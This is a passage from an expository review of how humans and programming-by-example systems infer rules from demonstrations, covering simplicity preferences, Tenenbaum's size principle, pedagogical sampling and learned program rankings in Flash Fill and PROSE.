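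Because people prefer familiar features, a rule's description length depends on what the learner has been doing. A feature the learner has just used in effect gets a shorter code. An assistant who has spent the morning filing one client's receipts by tax year will probably think of tax year first when the next client's receipts arrive, whether or not that client wants them filed that way.

### A preference for less flexible explanations

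Simplicity can also mean having few adjustable parts. Bayesian averaging penalizes additional adjustable parts through the Occam factor. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured whether and how strongly people apply the same penalty.

Their 202 participants saw ten red dots and two black shapes. The instructions compared the dots to seeds from a flower and the shapes to two flower beds, and participants had to choose the bed the flower grew in. In one version, the beds were a point and a line. The line is the more flexible explanation because the flower could stand anywhere along it.

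Suppose the line is one unit long, its middle is one unit from the point, and seeds scatter around their flower with a standard deviation of one unit. If the centre of the ten seeds is halfway between the point and the middle of the line, the best spot on the line fits the seeds exactly as well as the point does. But most other spots on the line fit worse, so the line's average likelihood is only about 70 per cent of the point's, and a Bayesian would choose the point.

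Piasini and colleagues tested four kinds of flexibility on four separate groups of about 50 people. For each kind they calculated a sensitivity, where 0 means judging by the best fit alone and 1 means applying exactly the Bayesian penalty. In a second task, 201 other people saw the same displays but had to say which shape was closer to the centre of the dots. Flexibility is irrelevant to that judgment, so the best sensitivity was 0.

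| Source of flexibility | First task (best value 1) | Second task (best value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality: how many ways a flower's position can vary | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Boundary: whether the best-fitting spot is at the edge of the shape | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Volume: how many distinguishable positions the shape contains | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Robustness: how the shape curves near the best-fitting spot | 2.21 | 2.27 |

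Participants are very unlikely to have learned these preferences during the first task, because ignoring flexibility would have lowered their accuracy by only about one percentage point, and they got feedback only after every hundred trials. The preferences persisted in the second task, even though they led people to answer a plain question about distance incorrectly. Neural networks that Piasini and colleagues trained on that task had sensitivities close to zero. The researchers suggest that people were unsure which spot on each shape was closest, and averaged over the possibilities without being asked to.

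People penalised an extra dimension more than four times as heavily as they should have, and they barely penalised volume. In the first task, people whose sensitivity to dimensionality was furthest from the ideal value of 1 tended to be the least accurate. Piasini and colleagues think people may give most weight to what is easiest to work out. It is easy to see that a line has more freedom than a point, but comparing volumes requires considering every position on both shapes.

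Similar preferences appear when people learn how one quantity depends on another. In *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle*, Narain, Smeets and colleagues (2014) had people shoot at a target that flashed on a screen. The target's position predicted when it would appear, and the researchers changed the function relating the two twice without telling participants. The function could be constant, linear or quadratic. Participants most often settled on the simplest function that fitted, and they learned simpler functions faster. The analysis itself penalises functions with more parameters, so the researchers checked it against a simulated participant that knew what kinds of function to expect.

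People can also choose too simple a rule. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) showed people five points and seven curves that fitted them, and collected 200 rankings of the curves. One curve had generated the points, another had the best score on a standard Bayesian measure, and the other five ranged from very smooth to very wiggly. The best-scoring curve came first in 37 per cent of the rankings. The true curve came first in 15 to 18 per cent, as did each of two curves smoother than the best-scoring one. Few people put a curve wigglier than the best-scoring one first.

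Wilson and colleagues conclude that people on average prefer overly simple explanations to overly complex ones. Their participants penalised the smoothest curves less than the Bayesian score did, and that score already tends to favour curves that are too smooth. Participants also differed widely from one another, often choosing very different-looking curves.

### Simplest in whose language?

*The language of geometry* (Amalric, Wang and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people with different backgrounds use the same rule language. A dot moved between the eight corners of an octagon, and participants guessed where it would go next. The researchers wrote a small language to describe such sequences. It has steps of one or two corners in either direction, reflections in four axes and a jump to the opposite corner. It can also repeat an instruction, or repeat a whole group of repeated instructions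 from a new starting point.

One of the sequences visits four neighbouring corners in order and then crosses to the mirror image of that arc. At the fifth corner, "keep going round" and "now flip the arc over" both fit everything the participant has seen, and the first is shorter. Among 23 French adults, 91 per cent got the fifth corner wrong, mostly by continuing round. When the sequence had no pattern, 70 per cent got that corner wrong, so choosing the simplest rule left them worse off than having no rule to follow. A model that always continued the shortest description of the sequence so far, with some noise in its estimates of length, made its errors at the same points as the adults.

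The researchers also tested French preschool children and 20 teenagers and adults from the Munduruku, an indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon. The Munduruku participants had little schooling and speak a language with few words for geometry. In all three groups, sequences with longer descriptions led to more errors. But some sequences with equally short descriptions in the researchers' description language differed greatly in difficulty. The table gives average error rates. The children and the Munduruku did the same version of the task, and the French adults did a longer one.

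| Sequence | Description length | French adults | Munduruku | French children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the octagon one corner at a time | 5 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Four parallel segments | 7 | 15% | 12% | 56% |
| Four diagonals | 7 | 27% | 59% | 78% |
| Two crosses | 7 | 27.5% | 78% | 82% |
| No pattern | 16 | 59.5% | 78% | 86% |

The diagonals and the crosses both require the jump to the opposite corner. The Munduruku participants found the crosses as hard as a sequence with no pattern, although in the researchers' language the crosses were as simple as the parallel segments.

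Amalric and colleagues could not explain the children's errors by adding any amount of noise to the full language. They got a good fit by assuming that the children used the same language with some parts usually unavailable. In the best-fitting version, the jump to the opposite corner was available 18 per cent of the time and nested repetition 14 per cent. For the Munduruku participants, the best-fitting values were 26 and 54 per cent. All three groups could therefore be following the shortest rule they can express and still expect different continuations. A learner that computes description lengths in the French adults' language would badly misjudge what a five-year-old sees in the diagonals.

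### When people prefer something narrower or longer

The best-known evidence that people don't always choose the simplest rule comes from the psychologist Peter Wason. In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960), he told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers and hear whether each one fitted, and they were to announce the rule once they felt sure. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", but only about one student in five got it right at the first announcement. The others typically began with a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two".

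"Each number is two more than the last" is no shorter than "each number is bigger than the last", so these students were not choosing the shortest rule. They had some reason for their guess, since they might have expected an experimenter who only wanted increasing numbers to give a less regular example. But their tests did not expose the mistake. A student who believes the rule is steps of two might propose 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. Both sets fit both rules, so neither answer helps the student choose between them. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have ruled out steps of two.

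People reconstructing someone else's procedure do not seem to look for the shortest one either. Ho, Sanborn and colleagues (2018), in *Human Priors in Hierarchical Program Induction*, used a game where a robot walks around a grid switching on lights. Their 77 participants watched the robot follow a path and then tried to write the program behind it, with a bonus for coming close to the original. A program has a main routine and subroutines it can call, and many different programs produce the same path.

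The participants' programs were longer on average than randomly sampled programs that produced the same path. Participants tended to write a short main routine that called a few long subroutines, with little nesting. Ho and colleagues could not distinguish the participants' programs from the random ones with a score based on length alone, but they could with a score that used twelve structural features.

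This suggests that length alone doesn't explain how people interpret other people's procedures, but the evidence has two limits. The random sample left out programs with useless subroutines, so the competing programs were all fairly tidy. Also, a person may write a long program because the shorter one never occurred to them. In an earlier study by the same research group, people who solved such puzzles themselves preferred shorter programs. Ho and colleagues suggest that a short main routine is easier to hold in working memory. If so, people may be trying to reduce something other than total length.

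People can find complexity itself appealing when they judge explanations of events. In *Evaluating Everyday Explanations* (2017), Zemla, Sloman and colleagues had people rate answers to everyday questions, taken from Reddit and other online sources. Simplicity did not predict which explanations people thought were good. They preferred those that named more causes, perhaps because several causes together make the outcome seem inevitable.

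Johnson, Valenti and Keil, in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (2019), argue that people favor both simplicity and complexity in explanations, and that the two preferences correspond to different parts of Bayes' rule. They say people take simplicity as a sign that an explanation has a high prior probability, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence well. In their experiments, the preference for simplicity was stronger when causes always produced their effects than when they did so only sometimes, and stronger for physical systems than for social ones.

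The first of these differences makes the causal studies weaker evidence against a preference for simplicity in underdetermined tasks, where a complex rule cannot fit the demonstrations better than a simple one. The second difference is harder to reconcile with that preference, because inferring what a demonstrator wants means explaining a person, and people seem readier to accept complicated explanations of people than of machines.

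### Guessing a rule that someone meant

In most of these experiments, nobody intended either rule. Abriola and colleagues could tell which boxes a participant accepted, but there was no demonstrator whom the participant could have misunderstood. Puzzles are closer to real demonstrations because their writers had a rule in mind.

Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 260 people up to 75 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection first made for testing AI. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to turn every connected group of fewer than three same-coloured tiles green.

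The larger of two experiments had 220 participants. About 74 per cent of them found the intended answer to a typical puzzle on the first attempt, though the figure ranged from 12 to 98 per cent across puzzles. Puzzles were harder when their rules combined more concepts, as judged by three raters, but grid size and the number of colours had no detectable effect. So people often recover someone else's rule from a few examples, and do so best when the rule is simple in terms of concepts such as objects, counting and symmetry.

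They also often made the same mistakes, and on many puzzles five or more people submitted the same wrong grid. In one puzzle about completing a rotated pattern, 54 people's first answer was right, but three particular wrong answers were together more common. Learners can evidently agree with each other and still misunderstand the demonstrator. Ahn and colleagues think these errors suggest that people share expectations about rules, which sometimes lead them to a rule that fits the examples but that the puzzle's author did not intend. They did not measure whether the popular wrong rules were shorter than the right ones.

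For a learner guessing what a person would infer, this evidence supports a strong penalty on rules much longer than their rivals, but gives little support for ranking rules by a difference of a bit or two. Nobody has shown that people respond to differences as small as the single bit that put "Do. Oliver" ahead of "Dr. Oliver" in the made-up language. Among Abriola and colleagues' participants, the choice between "and" and "or" made a difference of almost three bits. When candidate rules are close in length, the concepts the person has and has recently been using are a better guide.

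## When people teach by example, what do they expect the learner to infer?

People who give examples usually choose them to make their meaning clear, so a learner can treat the choice of examples as evidence about the rule. Wason's students therefore had some reason to read "steps of two" into 2, 4, 6.

This evidence belongs in the likelihood term of Bayes' rule. A learner can consider how probable it is that someone with a given rule in mind would have picked these particular examples, as well as whether the rule fits them. Two rules that fit equally well can then have different likelihoods, and the longer one can turn out to be more probable overall.

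### Why narrow rules gain from each example

Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, studied this with a number game. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The learner sees a few of the accepted numbers, chosen at random, and has to work out which others the program would accept.

Suppose the first number is 16, and the candidate rules are "even numbers" and "powers of two". There are 50 even numbers, so under that rule the chance of drawing 16 is 1 in 50. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64, so under the other rule the chance is 1 in 6. The number 16 therefore favours "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. With several independent draws, the chances multiply. For n examples that all fit the rule:

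P(examples | rule) = (1 / number of members)^n

Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle*. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the evidence favours "powers of two" over "even" by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. Each example offsets about three bits of description length, and the four together offset 12.2. If "even" were 12 bits shorter in the learner's language, it would start out 4,096 times as probable, but the four numbers would put "powers of two" ahead by 1.2 to 1. A fifth power of two would make that about 10 to 1. A learner that checked only whether each rule fits would still favour "even" by 4,096 to 1, however many powers of two it saw.

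Tenenbaum's eight participants behaved much as the principle predicts. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar chances of belonging, rating 8 a little higher than 9 and 17 higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't. After they saw four numbers that were merely close together, such as 16, 23, 19 and 20, their ratings fell with distance from those numbers and dropped below one half two or three places outside the range.

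His model weighted 5,083 possible sets of numbers and averaged their predictions. It accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the ratings, or 74 per cent without the size principle. A version that kept the principle but used only the narrowest rule that fitted accounted for 47 per cent, because its predictions after one example were far too certain.

A learner that uses the size principle also needs a preference for simpler rules. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" has only four members, so it makes the four examples about five times as probable as "powers of two" does. Tenenbaum's participants ignored such rules. To do the same, a learner needs a prior that penalizes the exceptions by more than 2.3 bits. Otherwise it will always conclude that the rule is a list of the examples it has seen.

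The principle also depends on where the examples came from. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) distinguishes *strong sampling*, where someone draws examples from the cases that fit the rule, from *weak sampling*, where someone picks cases without regard to the rule and then labels them. Under weak sampling, 16 is equally likely to come up under either rule. A run of four powers of two would be unlikely, but equally so under both rules, so the factor of 4,800 disappears. A spreadsheet user who fills in the top row of a column is doing something closer to weak sampling.

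### A learner that reasons about the demonstrator

A person who is teaching has a further reason to pick one example over another, because some examples rule out more of the learner's mistakes. Shafto and colleagues call this *pedagogical sampling*. In their model, the demonstrator chooses an example with a probability proportional to the learner's resulting belief in the intended rule, raised to a power α:

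P(example | rule) ∝ P_learner(rule | example)^α

When α is 0, the demonstrator picks at random among the examples that fit. As α increases, the demonstrator picks the best example more reliably. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. The learner then applies Bayes' rule, using the probability of the demonstrator's choices as the likelihood.

In a simplified number game, the demonstrator can show only 16, 10 or 6, and the candidate rules are "even", "powers of two" and "multiples of ten". "Even" is one bit shorter than either of the others, so its prior is 1/2 and theirs are 1/4 each.

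- A *literal* learner eliminates the rules that don't fit and rescales the priors. After 16, it gives "even" a probability of 2/3 and "powers of two" 1/3. After 6, only "even" remains.
- A demonstrator who means "even" works out what the literal learner would believe after each number: 2/3 after 16, 2/3 after 10, and 1 after 6. Choosing in those proportions means showing 16 or 10 with probability 2/7 each, and 6 with probability 3/7. A demonstrator who means "powers of two" can only show 16.
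- A *pragmatic* learner uses these choices as its likelihood. After 16, "even" scores 1/2 × 2/7 = 1/7, and "powers of two" scores 1/4 × 1 = 1/4. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 4/11 and 7/11.

| Number shown | Literal learner's belief in "even" | Chance of this number if the demonstrator means "even" | Chance if the demonstrator means the narrower rule that fits | Pragmatic learner's belief in "even" |
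|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 67% | 29% | 100% (powers of two) | 36% |
| 10 | 67% | 29% | 100% (multiples of ten) | 36% |
| 6 | 100% | 43% | no narrower rule fits | 100% |

The literal learner answers "even", the simplest rule, whichever number it sees. When the pragmatic learner sees 16, it answers "powers of two", with a probability of 64 per cent. Most of this difference comes from the size principle, since the probability would be 60 per cent even if the examples were drawn at random from each rule's members. The rest comes from the demonstrator's reason to prefer 6 when the rule is "even". If the demonstrator expects a pragmatic learner, and the learner expects that, the probability rises with each round of reasoning and settles at 75 per cent.

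The word "pragmatic" comes from linguistics. Someone who hears "some of the students passed" usually infers that some failed, because a speaker who knew all had passed would have said "all". Shafto and colleagues claim only that people's choices should resemble the result of such rounds of reasoning, not that people consciously go through them.

### How people choose examples

In the first experiment, 18 students saw rectangles on a screen and placed two points for each one to help another person work out where it was. The screen marked each point as inside or outside the rectangle. After an adjustment for area, 87 per cent of the inside points were in the corners, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random clicking, and 97 per cent of the outside points were in the band nearest the rectangle. It takes six points to fix a rectangle with certainty, four just outside it and two in opposite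 corners, but two well-placed points are enough for a good guess if the learner knows that the teacher chose them to show where the rectangle is.

Learners who believed that a teacher had picked two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, so they seemed to expect teachers to choose points there. Another group picked their own points and then found out whether they were inside, and their rectangles had no such pattern. No participant had a real partner, and the researchers generated the "teacher's" points, so the experiment measured what people expect of a teacher, not how well real pairs communicate.

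People also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. In another of the experiments, participants had to work out how three features affected one another from two trials, each of which switched one feature on. Suppose the teacher switches on the first feature in both trials, and all three come on each time. The first feature might cause both of the others, or it might cause the second, which causes the third. A teacher who wanted to show this chain would have used the second trial to switch on the middle feature. Participants who thought a teacher had chosen the trials more strongly favoured the explanation that the first feature caused both of the others than those who thought someone was exploring, although among people with no prior practice at teaching the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

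In this experiment, people who had first played the teacher showed all four effects the model predicted for learners, while those who had not showed only two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught can recall which examples they chose instead of working out what a teacher would do.

Real teaching can also be less orderly than the model. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied how people teach regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings, by giving examples that match and examples that don't. Helpful examples came in clusters, so each depended on the ones before it and their order mattered. A learner that expects clusters can learn a lot from them, but one that treats every example as an independent draw, as the size principle does, may count a run of close variants as far more evidence than it is.

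### Doing a task and showing it

When a demonstration is a sequence of actions, the demonstrator may just be doing the task, without trying to teach it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people who were doing a task with people who were showing it to someone else. In the first of two experiments, 59 people moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Often two routes were equally short, but one made the goal clear sooner. For the two goals where this made a difference, people who had to show a partner the goal approached it by the clearer route in an average of 1.82 out of three rounds, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to reach it.

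The second experiment had a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and the 58 participants knew which. Those who were just doing the task took efficient routes to the goal. Those who were demonstrating it went out of their way to cross several safe colours, and sometimes paced back and forth between them. They made an average of 1.38 returns to squares they had already visited, compared with 0.10 for the others. These detours lost them no extra points, because safe tiles had no penalty.

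Ho and colleagues also ran a standard *inverse reinforcement learning* algorithm on the paths. Such an algorithm uses behaviour to infer a *reward function*, which assigns a number to how good each state or action is. Although this one assumed that people were only doing the task, it recovered the tiles' values more accurately from the paths of people who were showing the task than from those of people who were only doing it. But the researchers allowed only the goal tile to have a positive value, so the algorithm could not make the obvious mistake of interpreting a detour over orange tiles as a liking for orange.

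Human observers also learned more when the demonstrator was trying to teach. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), new participants watched the 464 paths from the tile experiment and judged which colours were safe. Two people watched each path under each of two instructions, according to an earlier report, *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). One instruction said that the demonstrator knew someone was watching and was trying to show which colours were safe, and the other did not mention this. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing the task, but only 1.14 times as high when the observer had been told that the demonstrator was trying to teach.

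### Software that expects informative examples

Yewen Pu and colleagues applied the pragmatic model to programming by example in 2020. Their system worked through a full table of programs and examples, much like the one above. According to *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023), it let users communicate a program with fewer examples, without an explicit prior over programs or any training on examples from people. But a realistic rule language has far too many programs and examples to list in a table.

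Vaduguru and colleagues avoided the full table by using two neural networks to sample from it. One network proposed examples of a target regular expression, and the other proposed expressions that fitted the examples so far. From this small sample, the system chose the example most likely to lead a literal learner to the target. The researchers then trained both networks on the chosen examples and repeated the process for five rounds of 1,024 expressions each. The training used no human examples, but the researchers used 40 human-made sets to decide which round's network to keep.

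They then tested three versions of the learner with 11 people and 340 expressions. Participants gave one example at a time, up to ten, and saw the software's best guess after each. The table shows how often the software found the intended expression.

| How the learner was trained | Success within ten examples |
|---|---|
| Random examples only | 43.4% |
| Random examples, then human examples for 400 expressions | 58.7% |
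| Random examples, then examples chosen by the pragmatic method | 66.1% |

The standard errors are between four and five percentage points, so the gap between the last two is not reliable, but both clearly beat the first. In one case, a participant who wanted a 4 followed by at least two As gave a 4 with a long string of As. The learner trained on random examples guessed "one or more As", while the pragmatically trained learner guessed "two or more", a sensible guess because someone who would accept a single A could have shown it.

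The pragmatic version sometimes chose the broader rule. Another participant wanted any capital letters followed by two to four lower-case i's, and gave four matching strings whose capitals were all As or all Bs. The learner trained on random examples allowed only those two letters, while the pragmatic version correctly allowed any capital. The size principle alone would have favoured the narrower rule.

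These participants knew they were teaching and could choose each new example to correct the software's last mistake, unlike a spreadsheet user who types one result and expects the software to fill in the rest of the column.

### When the demonstrator was not teaching

Suppose that, in the cut-down game, 16 was just the next number on a list, and the demonstrator marked it "yes". The choice of number then has nothing to do with the rule, so "even" is still twice as likely as "powers of two". A literal learner, who answers "even", is wrong one time in three, while a pragmatic learner, who answers "powers of two", is wrong two times in three.

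"Dr. Rebecca" is a worse case because the demonstrator doesn't know which rules the learner is considering. Suppose the software starts with the letter-borrowing rule twice as probable as the intended one, and is designed to assume that the user knows this and could have filled in either Rebecca's row or Oliver's. A helpful user who meant "Dr." would tend to avoid Rebecca, since the software would probably misread that example. The same three steps as before therefore raise the odds on the wrong rule from 2:1 to 3.2:1. In reality, a user would hardly expect software to borrow the "r" from "Rebecca", and may have picked that row only because it came first.

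Shafto and colleagues found that a false belief about where examples came from changes what people learn. They gave 28 students 27 cards with lines of various lengths and asked them to choose three that would teach someone else the distribution of lengths. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line. The researchers then showed 84 other people three cards, chosen either by a student or at random, and told them, sometimes falsely, that a teacher had chosen the cards or that they were a random sample.

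People who believed a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of new lines than people who believed the cards were random. The range was narrowest among people who saw random cards but thought a teacher had picked them. Random cards tend to bunch around the middle, and these people evidently thought the bunching was deliberate. People who mistook a teacher's well-spread cards for a random sample accepted the widest range.

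In the tile experiment, by contrast, Ho and colleagues found no reliable sign that observers did worse when they mistook someone who was only doing the task for a teacher. The mistake did make observers more confident, by about 3.6 points on a 100-point scale.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer for a robot that doesn't know whether a person is teaching. They treat learning as a game in which the person and the robot receive the same payoff, and prove that in any such game, interpreting the person literally is more robust to mistakes about whether they are teaching. Their experiments with human data support the result.

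One can see why by comparing the two mistakes. If the robot is literal and the person is teaching, the person has chosen behaviour that works well on a literal robot. The outcome is then at least as good as if the person had not been teaching. If the robot expects teaching and the person is only doing the task, the robot is using the wrong interpretation, and a literal robot would have done at least as well. The inverse reinforcement learning algorithm in the tile experiment was in the first position, and it learned more from people who were showing the task although it did not know that they were. (This comparison assumes that a literal robot makes the best use of what a non-teacher does. The literal learner in the number game falls short of that when someone draws numbers at random from the rule's members, because it ignores the size principle.)

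The theorem does not establish how often each mistake will occur. If nearly everyone a system deals with is teaching, as in the study of regular expressions, the extra information may be worth the risk. A learner can also stay uncertain about whether the demonstrator is teaching and average over both possibilities. In the cut-down game, if a list would produce the three numbers equally often, "powers of two" becomes the better answer to 16 once the chance that the demonstrator is teaching exceeds 7/16, or about 44 per cent. The demonstrator's behaviour can help the learner estimate that chance. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that was unsure whether people were trying to inform it. The observer judged teaching more likely when it saw the detours of those who were showing the task than when it saw the direct routes of the others.

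Even a teacher who wants to help may not see what the learner sees. *Show or Tell?* (2020) tested the effect of this mismatch with a cooperative game in which teacher and learner sometimes perceived different things. The mismatch harmed verbal explanations more than demonstrations, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

### The kind of feedback is a choice too

A person supervising a robot can often choose between several kinds of feedback, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that this choice also carries information. In their simulation, a robot heads for a goal near a patch of lava, and the person can either correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction still crosses the lava, so the person switches the robot off. A robot that considers only the switch-off learns that stopping was better than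 carrying on. A robot that also considers the available corrections learns that stopping was better than any of them, and becomes more certain that lava is bad. In a second layout, the person corrects the path, and the robot can infer that reaching the goal matters, because the person could have switched it off instead.

Jeon and colleagues measured the robot's *regret*, the reward it loses by acting on what it has learned instead of on the true reward function. Regret was lower when the robot took into account which kind of feedback the person chose, and the advantage grew as the simulated person chose the better kind more reliably. A robot that assumed the choice was deliberate had high regret when the person picked between the two kinds at random. If the person chose with even moderate care, misjudging how much care did little harm. Jeon and colleagues therefore suggest not assuming a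 deliberate choice when people choose poorly. They tested this only on simulated people and leave open how well real people choose.

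## What happened when program synthesis preferred the shortest program?

Programming by example directly tests the preference for short rules, because the software has to pick one program and the rest of the user's column shows whether it picked well.

Most systems of this kind search a small, purpose-built language for programs that fit every demonstration, then rank those programs to choose one. Gulwani and Jain (2017), in *Programming by Examples*, describe a search that works backwards from the desired output. To find a program that joins two pieces of text, it splits the output in two and looks for programs that produce each part.

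Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, show how many programs can fit one demonstration. In their example, an Excel user wants "Mr." before each name in a column and types "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger". The "M" has to be fixed text, because the name contains no M. The "r" could be fixed text or copied from the name, and Flash Fill finds more than a thousand ways of copying it. It also finds more than ten thousand ways of copying "Roger", so over ten million programs fit this demonstration. Flash Fill keeps the ways of producing each piece in separate lists. Any item in one list can go with any item in the other, so about 11,000 entries are enough to represent all of these programs.

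Every program that copies the "r" from the name is wrong. For "Simon", in the next row, copying the first letter in lower case produces "Ms. Simon", and copying the last letter produces "Mn. Simon".

### How well the shortest program did

Flash Fill's first ranking followed Occam's razor. Gulwani designed it by hand to prefer programs that joined fewer pieces and used simpler patterns. Singh and Gulwani compared it with a ranking learned from real tasks, on 175 tasks from help forums and the Excel team, each with five demonstrations. The hand-made ranking needed an average of 4.17 demonstrations to get a task right, and the learned one needed 1.48. The table shows the results for one random split, with 123 tasks that were not used to train the learned ranking.

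| Demonstrations needed | Hand-made ranking | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 tasks | 91 tasks (74%) |
| At most two | 18 tasks | 110 tasks |
| All five | 72 tasks | 4 tasks |

The average of 4.17 probably understates how many demonstrations the hand-made ranking needed, because a task that would have needed eight still counted as five. The difference mattered commercially because, according to *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples*, Microsoft refused to release Flash Fill until it could learn common tasks from a single demonstration.

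Gulwani and Jain tested shortness as the only criterion for choosing a program. They trained a ranking on about 75 tasks, then used 300 others to compare it with picking a program at random and with picking the one with the fewest operators. The table gives the share of tasks on which each method's top choice was right.

| Demonstrations | Shortest program | Random choice | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
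| One | 2.4% | 14.2% | 69.2% |
| Two | 77.5% | 53.7% | 91.4% |
| Three | 88.0% | 77.0% | 96.5% |
| Four | 94.4% | 86.6% | 98.6% |

After one demonstration, the shortest program did worse than a random choice, probably because of how Gulwani and Jain measured length. They counted a piece of fixed text as one operator however long it was, so a program that writes "Mr. Roger" on every row needed only one. A second demonstration with a different output rules out that program, and from then on the shortest program did much better than a random choice.

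Choosing the rule with the fewest bits would have avoided this mistake. In the made-up language of eight words, a rule that always writes "Mr. Roger" is 93 bits long, and the intended rule is 46. But the rule that copies the "r" from "Roger" and puts it in lower case is 45 bits, so the shortest rule is still wrong.

After one demonstration, the learned ranking's first choice was also wrong on almost a third of tasks. Looking further down the ranking hardly helped, because the top five programs included a correct one on only 70.6 per cent of tasks.

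### Why no fixed price for constants works

Counting fixed text as shorter would not repair the length measure, because another of Singh and Gulwani's tasks needs the opposite preference. A user who wants to shorten first names to an initial types "M.Sipser" next to "Mark Sipser". The program should copy the "M" from the input. If it treats the "M" as fixed text, it turns "Louis Johnson" into "M.Johnson".

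In the made-up language, preferring the shortest program gives one of the two users the wrong result, however many bits a fixed character takes. Suppose one of the language's spare words is *Last*, which keeps only the last character of what follows. Copying the "r" from the end of "Roger" then takes two words, *Last Whole*, which total six bits. Copying the "M" from the start of "Mark Sipser" also takes two words and six bits, with *First Whole*. If a fixed character takes more than six bits, the shortest program copies both letters and writes "Mn. Simon". If it takes fewer, the shortest program fixes both letters and writes "M.Johnson".

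To treat the letters differently, a ranking has to consider their context. The "r" stands between an "M" and a full stop, which both have to be fixed text. The "M" of "M.Sipser" is a capital, and programs that people want often copy the first capital letter. Singh and Gulwani turned such clues into numbers, g₁ to gₘ, and gave each a weight:

score = w₀ + w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ

They learned the weights as follows:

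- For each demonstration in a training task, the software finds the programs that fit it.
- It labels a program right if it also fits the task's other demonstrations, and wrong if it doesn't. Nobody has to write out the intended program.
- It adjusts the weights so that, as often as possible, the highest-scoring right program scores above the highest-scoring wrong one.

The last step only needs one correct program to be ranked first, because any correct program will do what the user wants. A small change to the weights usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so the software can't use that count to adjust the weights gradually. Singh and Gulwani replaced the count with a smooth approximation. They also ran the training 1,000 times from different random starting weights, because a single run can get stuck on a poor solution.

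The ranking still depends partly on the number of pieces in a program, but the training tasks determine how much that number counts. The ranking therefore now reflects what Excel users tend to want, and it is not evidence about whether short rules are more likely to be true in general.

### Judging a program by what it does

A ranking learned from the structure of programs can still fail. The one Ellis and Gulwani built repeated the "Dr. Rebecca" error, so they also looked at each program's output on the rows the user had not filled in. These rows have no answers attached, but the software can run a program on them and check whether the results look sensible.

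When the task is to extract years, a program that takes the first number is shorter than one that finds the year, but it returns 64 on the second row, which stands out. The year program's results all look like results someone would want.

Another user has a column of codes, some of which lack a closing bracket, and demonstrates the fix by adding one to "[CPT-00350". PROSE chooses the simple program, which adds a bracket to every row, so a later code that already has its closing bracket ends up with two. The intended program is longer because it has to check whether the bracket is missing.

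The system detects such oddities by looking for a compact description of all the outputs, such as "[CPT-" followed by digits and a closing bracket. It builds these descriptions from about 30 kinds of text, including entries from 11 dictionaries (of names, for example). It then favours programs whose outputs fit a common pattern, especially if the user's demonstrations are typical of it.

This evidence depends on which rows are available to the software. Gulwani and Jain discuss the year task with only the first two rows, where taking the last number gives plausible years, and the mistake becomes apparent only in the third row. Even the intended rule can produce an odd result when the data contain an odd case.

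Ellis and Gulwani also drew evidence from the *execution trace*, a record of the steps a program takes as it runs. The program that writes "Do. Oliver" reads the first letter of the name to complete the title, then reads it again as part of the whole name. Programs that people want seldom extract overlapping parts of the input, so the system learned to treat overlap as a strong sign of error. Extracting the same text twice was a weaker sign of error, and extracting neighbouring pieces was a weak sign that the program was right.

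The system scored only the 1,000 programs that PROSE ranked highest, so a hand-made preference for simple programs still determined which ones it considered. It then added the probabilities of programs that gave the same outputs and chose the outputs with the largest total. The table shows how often every output was right on 447 text-editing tasks and 488 text-extraction tasks.

| Basis for choosing | Editing | Extraction |
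|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the shortlist | 13.7% | 14.7% |
| Execution trace | 46.1% | not applicable |
| Program structure | 57.9% | 49.9% |
| Outputs | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| All of these kinds of evidence | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| PROSE's hand-made ranking | 76.4% | 65.8% |

The learned rankings were tested on tasks they had not trained on, while PROSE's designers had tuned it on these same tasks. The ranking based on program structure scored much higher on its training tasks (77.9 per cent for editing) than on new ones, so it had partly learned the peculiarities of the training tasks. The score of the ranking based on outputs dropped by less than two points from training tasks to new ones. Combining the different kinds of evidence improved the results for editing, but adding program structure to outputs made almost no difference for extraction.

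These figures measure only how well each ranking chose among programs. Ellis and Gulwani gave each task as many demonstrations as it took for a correct program to reach the shortlist. One demonstration was enough, though, for 91 per cent of the editing tasks and all the extraction tasks.

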